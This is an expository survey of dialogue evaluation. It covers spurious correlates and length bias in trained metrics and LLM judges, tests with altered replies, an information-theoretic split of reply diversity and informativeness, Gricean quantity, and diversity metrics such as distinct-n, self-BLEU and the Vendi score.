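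Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define a spurious correlate as a feature that correlates with human scores in the data on which researchers happen to test a metric, but not in a carefully constructed test. They point out that a simple grammar checker would look like an excellent judge of conversation if the test set contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense.

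One study compared three trained dialogue metrics with the reply's length and its perplexity, neither of which depends on the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is according to a language model. On Topical-Chat, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human ratings significantly better than any of the trained metrics. On two other datasets, the best simple measure did about as well as the best trained metric. On PersonaChat, a metric called USL-H had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length.

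That alone doesn't prove that USL-H relied on length, since good replies may really be longer. Stronger evidence comes from summarisation, where Durmus and colleagues could test measures on systems for which a surface feature no longer tracked quality. They studied faithfulness. A summary is faithful if it contains nothing the article doesn't support. Summaries that copy long passages are usually faithful, so the amount of copying is a fair guide to faithfulness across a mixed group of systems. But the best systems of the time stayed faithful while rephrasing the article, and they all copied about equally little. For pairs of systems, the table shows how often each measure picked the one people had found more faithful.

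| Measure | All 16 systems | Faithful systems that rephrase |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of copying | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC (trained) | 79% | 38% |
| DAE (trained) | 80% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore copying | 85% | 59% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The right-hand column covers only some of the 16 systems, and so few pairs that 38% may not be reliably worse than chance. But a developer who trusted DAE because of the 80% would have had no useful guidance in choosing between two modern systems.

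The last row shows the researchers' own remedy. They added a second network to predict the amount of copying from the metric's internal representation of the text, and trained the metric to make this prediction difficult. That helped, but 59% is still a weak result, and the method works only against known shortcuts.

How well dialogue metrics agree with human ratings also depends on the test data. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on ten datasets of rated conversations. The table shows Spearman's ρ between five of these metrics and human ratings of single replies. The version of USR tested was trained on Topical-Chat.

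| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | DailyDialog | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

ADEM did poorly on Twitter, the kind of data it was trained on, and was close to useless everywhere else. Lowe and colleagues had seen a sign of this when they left one source of replies out of the training data and tested ADEM on that source alone. The average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.15, and it was 0.03 when the Dual Encoder was the source left out. Replies from a single source probably vary less in quality, which would itself lower the correlation, but a developer scoring a new system also has replies from a single source that ADEM wasn't trained on.

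USR led on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, the two collections on which its designers had developed it, but did worse than BLEU on Twitter. Its result on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, depended partly on whose replies it scored. USR reached 0.64 on a set where people had written some of the replies and an older, weaker kind of network had written others, so good and bad replies were easy to tell apart. It reached only 0.06 on replies from stronger systems.

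### Replies written to fool a metric

Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by writing replies that have the suspected feature and little else. Vasselli and colleagues report that Sai and others tested ADEM this way in 2019 and found that it gave unsuitable scores to several kinds of corrupted reply. They add that few designers of new metrics have run such tests since.

In January 2025 they published a larger test of their own, with about twenty altered replies for each of 160 conversations. Some were stock phrases, such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?" Others were ungrammatical versions of the human reply, with the words jumbled, repeated or reduced to nouns. A third group repeated the previous speaker's line, alone or in front of the human reply, and a fourth put a label such as "user:" before the human reply. The table shows how often each metric failed to score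 the human reply above the altered one on the DailyDialog conversations. The last column gives each metric's agreement with human ratings of overall quality (Kendall's τ).

| Metric | Stock phrase | Ungrammatical | Repeated line | Speaker label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 6% | 3% | 76% | 7% | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5, written score | 4% | 6% | 48% | 11% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, written score | 2% | 5% | 6% | 27% | 0.56 |
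| GPT-4o, weighted score | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 0.53 |

UniEval is a smaller model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply. In most cases, it scored a copy of the previous line at least as highly as a real answer. Vasselli and colleagues suggest a reason that would also apply to USR's classifier. The bad replies used in training often come from unrelated conversations, so a model can succeed by checking whether a reply is on the same topic as the previous line. A copy of that line matches its topic at least as closely as any real answer does.

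Agreement with people isn't enough to choose a metric, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. The version that wrote its score as a whole number agreed with people slightly better than the version that used weighted scores. But whole-number scores often tie, and this version failed to score the human reply above the labelled one 27% of the time, compared with 3% for the weighted version.

Stock phrases seldom beat the human reply, which is encouraging because bland replies can do well on BLEU. But the test was easy, because it compared stock phrases with relevant replies written by people. A developer is more likely to compare a bland reply with one that is specific and partly wrong. Grammatical stock phrases also kept high naturalness scores, as they should. Only the content and relevance scores could show that they were bland, so a judge that reports only naturalness would miss the problem.

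### Length

Translation has the same problem as chat. Translators and their employers often need to judge a translation when no reference exists, so they use quality estimators, which are metrics that use only the source text and the translation. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, first published October 2025, since revised) tested whether such metrics treat long and short texts alike.

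They took professionally corrected translations in ten languages, which they assumed to be free of errors, and scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. The score should stay the same if no segment contains an error, but all six metrics gave lower scores to the five-segment passages in every language. On a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was between 4 and 8 points for the trained metric MetricX, and between 1.8 and 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. A judge based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, lowered its scores by as much as 13.5 points, more than the deduction for three minor errors.

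Part of this may be reasonable, since an estimator that assigns each sentence some chance of error should predict more errors in a longer text. With a 10% chance of a minor error in each added segment, four more segments should lower the score by 4 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 points, but most of the drops were much larger. The translations may also not have been perfect, as was assumed. Kim and colleagues found errors in many of WMT's professional references, and any real errors would accumulate with length.

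A second experiment avoids both difficulties. The researchers had a language model write longer and shorter translations of the same text, and kept 1,759 pairs that two professional translators had independently judged equal in quality. A metric with no length bias would score the shorter version higher half the time. MetricX did so for 56% of pairs translated from English and 52% of pairs translated into English. For CometKiwi, another trained metric, the figures were 50% and 60%. Two judges based on small models were close to 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the shorter version higher in only 41% and 42% of pairs. Both small judges had given the longer passages lower scores in the first experiment, so a metric can penalise added sentences without favouring the shorter of two equally good translations.

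Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX's drop on longer passages to its training data. Human raters deduct points for each error, so longer texts have lower scores on average, and long texts without errors are rare. A model trained on these scores can easily learn to treat length as a sign of error. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased in the paraphrase comparison. Training it to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by the length, made the drop on longer passages smaller. Companies also use quality estimators to select training data for new translation systems, so a preference for one length can pass into those systems.

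### Judges that mix up criteria

Many researchers ask a language-model judge for separate scores, such as one for fluency and another for informativeness. These scores are useful only if each responds to its own quality. Hu and colleagues doubted that GPT-3.5's scores did, because its scores for different qualities of a summary agreed with one another more closely than human scores did. Its score for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of a different quality better than human ratings of the same quality.

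To investigate, they took 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, and altered each in 18 ways. Every change was meant to damage one quality, along with any broader quality that includes it:

- fluency: repeated information, passive voice, inverted word order;
- coherence: unsuitable connecting words, sentences in the wrong order;
- grammaticality: wrong verb forms, swapped words, spelling mistakes;
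- simplicity: uncommon phrases, complicated sentences;
- informativeness: shortened text, general words in place of specific ones, a missing sentence;
- freedom from invented content: unsupported details, an unsupported continuation;
- freedom from contradiction: wrong names or things, conflicting facts, added negation.

In one of the originals, a man called Josh wants to buy a tablet. The version with general words replaces "Samsung tablet" with "Korean-brand device". Forty people checked a sample of the altered texts. When they had detailed definitions of the qualities, they agreed with the researchers 94% of the time about which scores a change should affect.

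The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell after five of the changes, for a quality that should have scored lower and for one that should not have.

| Change | Should fall | Fall | Should stay the same | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | Informativeness | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Fluency | 2.80 |
| Sentences in wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammaticality | 0.17 |
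| Missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Coherence | 0.09 |
| General words for specific ones | Informativeness | 0.16 | Simplicity | 0.10 |

Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's informativeness score more than five times as much as a missing sentence did, even though only the missing sentence removes information. A researcher who used this score to compare two systems may well have been measuring their spelling rather than their informativeness. Contradictions lowered every score, including fluency, even though a false sentence can be fluent.

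GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for evaluation, did worst on both counts. GPT-3.5 showed much the same pattern with more detailed definitions or none at all. The researchers also told the judges to consider only the stated quality, had them list specific faults before scoring, and had them check their own evaluations, but none of these measures helped consistently.

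People weren't perfect either. Like GPT-3.5, they tended to overlook repetition when rating fluency, although the definition mentioned it.

These models are several generations old, and the texts were not conversations, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a judge of late 2026. But the method is easy to reuse. Anyone who wants an informativeness score for chat can remove the informative part of some replies, misspell words in others, and see which change affects the score more. Diversity would need a different test, because a judge that reads one reply at a time can't compare it with others.

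### How good judges have to be

Survey data from newer papers also suggest that language-model judges agree with people more on overall quality than on particular qualities. Yang and colleagues collected comparisons between judges and people from 70 papers. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with large differences between studies.

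Language-model judges are still worth using. On Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's scores for overall quality had a Kendall's τ of 0.62 with the human ratings collected by Mehri and Eskenazi, compared with 0.49 for UniEval. As a single score for ranking replies, GPT-4o's is far more useful than BLEU has been in conversation, and a judge also outperformed BLEU in the 2026 translation results.

People also disagreed with each other. Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators were all dialogue researchers with detailed instructions, but the average correlation between two of them on Topical-Chat was 0.72 for overall quality and only 0.49 for naturalness. One annotator's overall ratings depended mostly on whether a reply sounded natural, while another's depended more on whether it used the supplied fact.

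Such disagreement limits how high any metric's correlation can be. Suppose that each person's rating is the reply's true quality plus some random error, independent of everyone else's and of the same typical size. If the correlation between two people's ratings is 0.49, then a metric that returned the true quality exactly would still have a correlation of only

√0.49 = 0.70

with the ratings of one person. A correlation of 0.4 with that person would then correspond to 0.4 / 0.70, or about 0.57, with the true quality. Averaging the ratings of several people raises the limit. Low figures for fluency may have another innocent cause as well: if nearly all the texts are fluent, there is little variation left for a judge and a person to agree about.

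Neither explanation accounts for the results from Hu and colleagues' altered texts, where the researchers knew in advance which scores should fall. Random error in human ratings can't explain why misspelling a summary lowered its informativeness score more than removing a sentence did, or why there was a preference for longer translations that professionals had judged equal to shorter ones.

Researchers who use a judge therefore need to check it against people on the quality they care about, and most don't. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Judges overtook human evaluation in 2025, when 46% of papers used a judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% compared a judge with people. After accounting for year and type of task, papers that use a judge are more likely than others to report human evaluation too, so judges haven't simply replaced it. But dialogue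 researchers now ask human evaluators about informativeness much less often than they used to.

BLEU, one of the older metrics, is still the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue papers. In a sample of 50 papers, at most 36% of the mentions of a metric came with a statement of what quality it was supposed to measure.

Of the 433 papers that used both a language-model judge and human evaluation, 179 never compared the two. About three quarters of those had scored at least one quality both ways, so the comparison would have taken little extra work.

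## What informativeness and diversity each mean

Zhang and colleagues treat informativeness and diversity as separate problems because a chatbot can have either quality without the other. They give four ways of saying "I don't know" as an example of replies that are diverse but uninformative. They count the replies of a chatbot that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz" as informative but not diverse.

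Other researchers have often treated the two as the same. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed the criteria used in 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 that had people judge chatbots. They concluded that "diversity" had the same definition as "informativeness", namely that a reply provides new information, and recommended keeping only "informativeness", the more common term. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) discusses mutual information, which measures how much replies depend on their prompts, under the heading "Response Diversity". Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, argue that choosing replies for high mutual information, as Li and colleagues did in 2015, deals with relevance rather than diversity in general, because it rewards replies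 from which one could guess the prompt.

The variety of a chatbot's replies is the exact sum of two parts, only one of which is related to the prompt. Separating the two resolves much of this disagreement.

### Splitting the variety of replies

Suppose that prompts arrive at random. Let p(s) be the probability of the prompt s, and p(t|s) the probability that the chatbot answers it with the reply t. Over all prompts together, the reply t has the probability

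p(t) = Σₛ p(s) p(t|s)

and the entropy of the pooled replies is

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

This is the chatbot's diversity across prompts. To find its diversity per prompt, one sends the same prompt many times, computes the entropy of the replies, and averages the result over all prompts. The average is the conditional entropy of T given S:

H(T|S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

It is 0 if the chatbot always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

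The physicist Edward Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains mutual information with two people and a bad telephone line. Alice sends a letter of the alphabet, and Bob may mishear it. Before he hears anything, his uncertainty about the letter is its entropy. Afterwards some uncertainty remains, and its average is the conditional entropy. The difference is what Bob has learned. With a chatbot, the prompt takes the place of Alice's letter and the reply takes the place of the sound Bob hears:

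I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

If p(s,t) is the probability that the prompt s and the reply t occur together, this difference equals

I(S;T) = Σ p(s,t) log₂ [p(s|t) / p(s)]

By Bayes' rule, p(s|t) / p(s) is the same as p(t|s) / p(t). Substituting that ratio and splitting the logarithm gives

I(S;T) = −Σ p(s,t) log₂ p(t) + Σ p(s,t) log₂ p(t|s)

In the first sum, adding up p(s,t) over all prompts leaves p(t), so the sum is H(T). The other sum is −H(T|S). Therefore

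H(T) = H(T|S) + I(S;T)

Diversity across prompts is diversity per prompt plus the dependence of the reply on the prompt. Witten shows that mutual information, which measures this dependence, is never negative and is 0 only if the prompt and reply are independent, meaning that the chatbot ignores the prompt.

The ratio p(t|s) / p(t) closely resembles the one that Galetzka and colleagues use to detect bland replies. In the earlier example of "Twenty-five" as a reply to "How old are you?", the ratio was 100, and its logarithm is about 6.6 bits. A completely bland reply scores 0 bits. Mutual information is the average of these logarithms over everything the chatbot says.

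### Four chatbots

Suppose people send a chatbot four prompts equally often: "What should I cook tonight?", "Can you recommend a film?", "What can I give my dad for his birthday?" and "Where should we go on Sunday?" The table compares four chatbots, with all values in bits.

| Chatbot | Replies | Diversity across prompts | Diversity per prompt | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
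| B | One of four evasions, at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | One fitting reply for each prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | Two fitting replies for each prompt, chosen evenly | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Chatbot C always answers the prompts with "Lentil soup", "*Alien*", "A good torch" and "The seaside", in that order. Each reply has a probability of 1/4 over all prompts, so C's diversity across prompts is 2 bits. B has the same diversity, because its four evasions also have a probability of 1/4 each. But B's replies are just as unpredictable when the prompt is known, so its mutual information is zero, whereas the prompt completely determines C's replies. D has eight replies with a probability of 1/8 each, which gives a diversity of 3 bits, 1 of which comes from the choice between two replies to the same prompt.

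If a researcher collected replies to many prompts and measured their diversity, B and C would score the same, even though C always answers and B never does. Sending one prompt repeatedly would make B look better. A chatbot that gives C's reply half the time and "I don't know" the other half also has 2 bits of diversity across prompts, of which 1 bit is diversity per prompt and 1 bit is mutual information. The total alone therefore can't show which of these chatbots is most useful.

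The identity also explains why a remedy for bland replies can look like one for lack of diversity. If diversity per prompt stays the same, each extra bit of mutual information adds a bit of diversity across prompts. Zhang and colleagues use this relation to argue that their method of making replies more informative should also make them more diverse. Replacing A with C would raise diversity across prompts from 0 to 2 bits, but everyone who asked what to cook would get the same reply about lentil soup. The heading "Response Diversity" therefore suits mutual information only if "diversity" means variety across prompts. Khayrallah and Sedoc are right that mutual information doesn't cover other kinds of diversity.

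Ecologists have the same problem when they ask why a region has many species. Each wood may have many species, or each may have only a few that differ from those in other woods. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) uses the ecologists' terms: alpha diversity within each place, beta diversity between places, and gamma diversity for the whole region. Reeve and colleagues prefer to state diversity as an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. An entropy of H bits gives an effective number of 2 to the power H. The sum of entropies then becomes a product, so D's eight effective replies are 2 per prompt times 4 distinct sets of replies.

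Effective numbers also make it easier to see what is wrong with B's score. B has four effective replies, but they differ only in form, since all four have the same content. Reeve and colleagues use a measure that allows for similarity between species. Applied to B, it replaces each reply's probability with its average similarity to a reply drawn at random. If two different evasions have a similarity of 0.9, on a scale where identical replies have 1, the average is

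0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925

and the effective number is 1 / 0.925, or about 1.08. B then has hardly more variety than A. The result depends on the 0.9, of course, and somebody has to decide how similar two replies are before anyone can use the formula.

Even variety of content isn't always desirable. A chatbot that gave a different answer each time it was asked what colour grass is would have high diversity per prompt because it was unreliable. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) proposes that the right amount of diversity depends on the previous speaker's speech act, such as asking a question or giving thanks. Expert creative writers rated how much conversations invited many different replies, and their ratings differed significantly between speech acts. A single target for diversity per prompt would therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for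 others.

### What mutual information leaves out

Zhang and colleagues want informative replies to be relevant and to address the prompt fully, and they propose mutual information as the measure. Their own example doesn't meet it if the chatbot says "I like music" to every prompt, because that is chatbot A with a different phrase and its mutual information is 0. The example works only if the chatbot gives that reply to certain prompts and other replies to the rest, which would make it like chatbot C. Even then, the measure has trouble with the contrast they draw. After "What sort of music do you like?", "I like music" and "I like jazz" may identify the prompt about equally well, but only "I like jazz" answers it.

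A chatbot that repeats the prompt scores even higher. Anyone who reads the reply knows the prompt for certain, so H(S|T) is 0 and the mutual information is H(S), the highest possible value. With the four prompts above, that is 2 bits, the same as for C and D. The user learns nothing from such a reply, so Galetzka and colleagues count repetition and blandness as separate ways of being uninformative. In their example of repetition, one speaker mentions that *Pulp Fiction* came out in 1994, and the other asks whether the first speaker knew that the film came out in 1994.

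Mutual information can be high even when the replies don't make sense. Suppose C swapped two of its answers, recommending *Alien* to people who asked what to cook and lentil soup to people who wanted a film. If it always made the same swap, its mutual information would still be 2 bits. In practice, researchers can estimate the probability of the prompt given the reply with a model trained on human conversations, and such a model should assign a low probability to a request for a film given the reply "Lentil soup". That is a good reason to associate the method with relevance, as Khayrallah and Sedoc do, but the method favours sensible replies because of the human data, not because of how mutual information is defined.

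Human data protect less against false replies. Khayrallah and Sedoc give "Grass is purple" as an untruthful answer to "What color is grass?", and it is as obviously an answer to that question as "Grass is green". Suppose a chatbot is asked four equally likely yes-or-no questions, two with the right answer "Yes" and two with "No". The mutual information between the questions and its replies is 1 bit if it always answers correctly, 1 bit if it always answers wrongly, and 0 if it picks each answer by tossing a coin. If the right answer to all four questions is "Yes", a chatbot that is always correct also scores 0 bits, the same as one that always says "I don't know".

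The measure also has an upper limit. The words "Lentil soup" already identify the prompt, so a complete recipe adds nothing to the mutual information, even if it is more useful to the cook. The limit depends on the set of prompts. Four equally likely prompts allow at most 2 bits and 1,024 allow at most 10, so figures from different sets are not comparable.

These gaps come from the purpose of the theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to describe how to reproduce a message at the far end of a telegraph or telephone line. He wrote that the set of possible messages from which the sender had chosen mattered to this engineering problem, and that meaning was irrelevant to it. In his introduction to the theory, Warren Weaver warned against confusing information in this sense with meaning, because a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts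 of it. Shannon's definition suits Bob, who wants to know which letter Alice sent, but the person who reads a chatbot's reply wrote the prompt and has no uncertainty about it.

What the user lacks is the answer. If X stands for whatever the user wants to know, a closer measure of informativeness would be the conditional mutual information

I(X;T|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|S,T)

Informativeness is the user's average uncertainty about what they want to know after writing the prompt, minus the average uncertainty that remains after reading the reply. If someone asks which platform a train leaves from and thinks four platforms are equally likely, they start with 2 bits of uncertainty. A correct answer that they trust removes both bits, "One or two" removes 1 bit, and "I don't know" or a repetition of the question removes none. Nobody can compute informativeness from the prompt and reply alone, because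 it also depends on what the user knew beforehand and whether they believe the reply.

Mutual information between prompt and reply is much easier to estimate because it needs only text. It measures how specific replies are to their prompts, and bland replies lack this specificity. It doesn't measure whether a reply is true, new to the user or sufficient for their purpose, so researchers have to check those in some other way.

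### How much a speaker should say

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) judged informativeness by the purpose of the conversation. He assumed that people in conversation normally cooperate, and listed maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The first maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required" for the purposes of the exchange. The second is to give no more information than that. If you are helping somebody mend a car and they need four screws, Grice wrote, they expect you to hand them four, rather than two or six.

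By this standard, "Lentil soup" could be the ideal answer for a friend in a supermarket queue and far too little for someone at the stove. Both might give the same prompt, so a judge who sees only the prompt and the reply may have to guess how much information the speaker needed.

Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much. He thought that saying too much might merely waste time, though extra information can also raise side issues or make the listener look for a point that isn't there. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered such cases. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) offers some support for treating too much information differently from too little. It identified 135 exchanges in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, may have given the wrong amount of information. Some users lowered their ratings when Alexa gave too little, but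 they seemed less sensitive to too much. The analysis was mainly qualitative, and people may well expect something different from a long written reply, which they can skim.

The demand for information can also conflict with the demand for evidence, which belongs to Grice's category of Quality. In one of his examples, A is planning a holiday in France and asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than A needs, but B doesn't know the town and would lack adequate evidence for naming one. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) combines the two categories into a rule that the confidence and elaborateness of an assertion should be in proportion to what the speaker knows. Its examples include the cautious claim that some studies suggest a link between lack of sleep and poorer memory, and the unqualified claim that lack of sleep destroys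 the brain's ability to retain anything. Both would be specific replies to a question about sleep and memory, so mutual information gives no reason to prefer the cautious one.

A reply can also convey more than its words state. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader knows the teacher could have said more, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. An assessment of only the literal content would miss the most important information in the letter.

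Grice's account also implies that "I don't know" is a fault only if the speaker could have said something better. Khayrallah and Sedoc tested this condition by comparing the probability a chat model gave to the real reply in a conversation with the probability it gave to "I don't know", adjusting for length. The conversations came from the model's training data, so it should have given the real reply the higher probability.

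The original model preferred "I don't know" for 71.5% of the prompts. Khayrallah and Sedoc then tried to fix this in two ways. They searched for better training settings, and they used an existing method to remove training replies that could follow many different prompts. Crowdworkers rated replies to 100 other prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of replies | Real reply preferred to "I don't know" | Coherence | Interestingness |
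|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.5% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Better settings | 95.3% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data | 37.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data and better settings | 89.2% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| People | – | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Better settings almost eliminated the preference for "I don't know", but the replies were hardly more interesting. The model may have used other bland phrases instead, which the test didn't include, or people may find replies dull for reasons other than blandness. Combining both remedies produced the most interesting replies of any model, but also the least coherent with the conversation.

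## What diversity metrics count and what they miss

A diversity metric takes a set of replies and returns one number. It uses no reference and usually no prompt, so the result depends on how the researcher put the set together. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, describe two ways to do this. The researcher can collect one reply to each prompt in a test set and score them all together (diversity across prompts), or score several replies to each prompt and average the results (diversity per prompt). The choice can change how chatbots compare. For example, chatbots B and C tie across prompts but not per prompt.

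### Distinct-n and entropy

The most widely used metric is distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced in their work on bland replies:

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the set) / (all n-grams in the set)

The replies "I like music" and "I like jazz" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. They contain four bigrams, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 3/4, or 0.75. Some versions of distinct-2 divide by the number of words instead of the number of bigrams.

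The formula ignores how often each n-gram occurs. Zhang and colleagues, who separated informativeness from diversity in 2018, give the example of a text with 100 words, all of them either A or B. If each occurs 50 times, distinct-1 is 2/100 = 0.02. If A occurs once and B 99 times, distinct-1 is still 0.02, though most people would call the even mixture more diverse. They therefore proposed using the entropy of the n-grams. If F(w) is the number of times the n-gram w occurs and F is the total number of n-grams, then

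Ent-n = −Σ (F(w)/F) log₂ (F(w)/F)

The even mixture has an entropy of 1 bit. The uneven one has

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits

Distinct-n also depends on length, because every extra word adds 1 to the total but adds to the number of different words only if it hasn't occurred before. Psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's language in the 1940s found that it fell as a child said more. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that a developer can easily change a chatbot's distinct-n by adjusting a setting that changes the length of its replies.

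Their correction divides by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length. Suppose that a program picks each of C words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The probability that a particular word never comes up is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V times the probability that a word does come up. If N is the number of different words in the actual replies, the expectation-adjusted distinct score is

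EAD = N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The table applies both formulas to a program that writes 100 replies by picking words at random from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Only the length of the replies changes.

| Words per reply | Total words | Different words expected | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 394 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

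Liu, Sabour and colleagues compared the distinct score with EAD, which corrects it for length, on ten methods of training a chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 100 groups of 15 replies from each method for diversity. On everyday conversations from DailyDialog, two methods tied on distinct-1 at 2.35%, though their replies averaged 8.7 and 9.9 words. EAD scored the method with longer replies higher, at 5.23% to 4.80%, and the crowdworkers also rated it more diverse. Across all ten methods, the correction raised Spearman's ρ with the human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles.

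Ten methods are too few to settle how good distinct-1 and EAD are. On DailyDialog, their Pearson correlations with the human scores were 0.67 and 0.70, respectively, but one method, AdaLab, scored far higher than the others on both metrics and also had the highest human score. Without AdaLab, the correlations fall to about 0.34 and 0.40.

The correction is only approximate because real words aren't equally likely. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that as text length increased, EAD stayed steady on film subtitles but fell on Twitter, perhaps because people convey more with each word when length is limited. They advise checking how the score behaves on the training data before using it.

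The correction also does almost nothing for small sets. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size used in their simulations, the formula's expected number of different words in ten ten-word replies is 99.8 out of 100, so EAD is practically equal to distinct-1. Ordinary text repeats words like "the" well before the hundredth word, so the penalty for length remains. Researchers now apply the formula to such sets. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes it for ten outputs per prompt and, for longer n-grams, replaces the vocabulary size V with Vⁿ. For bigrams that is over 900 million possibilities, so the result is practically equal to distinct-2.

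Entropy tends to err in the opposite direction. If all the n-grams in a set are different, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, so 100 different four-word sequences have an entropy of 6.6 bits and 200 have 7.6. Four-word sequences seldom repeat, so a system can gain almost a bit by doubling the length of its replies. The same increase in length can lower distinct-n.

### Comparing replies with one another

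Self-BLEU uses BLEU without a human reference. For each reply in a set, the program treats the other replies as references and computes BLEU. With m replies t₁ to tₘ,

self-BLEU = (1/m) Σ BLEU(tᵢ, the other replies)

A score of 1 means that the replies repeat one another completely, and lower scores mean more diversity. If all the other replies serve as references together, a larger set gives each reply more chances of a match, so scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Some researchers compare the replies two at a time instead. The calculation is slow for a large test set, since 2,000 replies make about two million pairs.

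Self-BLEU detects the repetition of whole texts, but word entropy doesn't. If a chatbot answers every prompt with the same varied paragraph, its combined output has the same word entropy as that paragraph, because each word's share is the same in a thousand copies as in one. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), the text generator with the highest single-word entropy in the benchmark had a self-BLEU of 1.000, the maximum. Another generator repeated blocks of text within each sample, and neither measure detected it.

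Paraphrases are a greater problem for self-BLEU. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set says almost the same thing four times in different word orders. The other is more varied, and in one of its sentences the couple goes for a walk without the dog. Subtracting self-BLEU from 1, so that higher means more diverse, gives the paraphrases 0.59 and the more varied set 0.49.

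To compare meanings, researchers can turn each reply into a vector and measure the distance between vectors. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give a general recipe that turns any measure of similarity into a measure of diversity:

diversity = −(average similarity over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of replies)

With sentence embeddings, the similarity is usually the cosine between two vectors. Paraphrases then count as similar even if they share few words. But embeddings capture topic better than they capture what a speaker says about it, so "I loved the film" and "I hated the film" may count as similar too.

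An average also doesn't show how the replies are grouped. Suppose one chatbot gives five copies each of two unrelated replies. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are identical and 25 have nothing in common, so the average similarity is 20/45, or 0.44. A second chatbot that gives ten different replies gets the same score if every pair has a similarity of 0.44.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, distinguishes them. It is an effective number of different replies, like the one that Reeve and colleagues use for species. The program makes a table K of the similarity between every two replies, with 1 for each reply's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by m. It then computes the eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₘ, which add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions. The score is

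Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two replies with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the replies are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 1/2, and the score is 2. The chatbot with two unrelated replies therefore scores 2 even with five copies of each, while the one with ten moderately similar replies scores 6.

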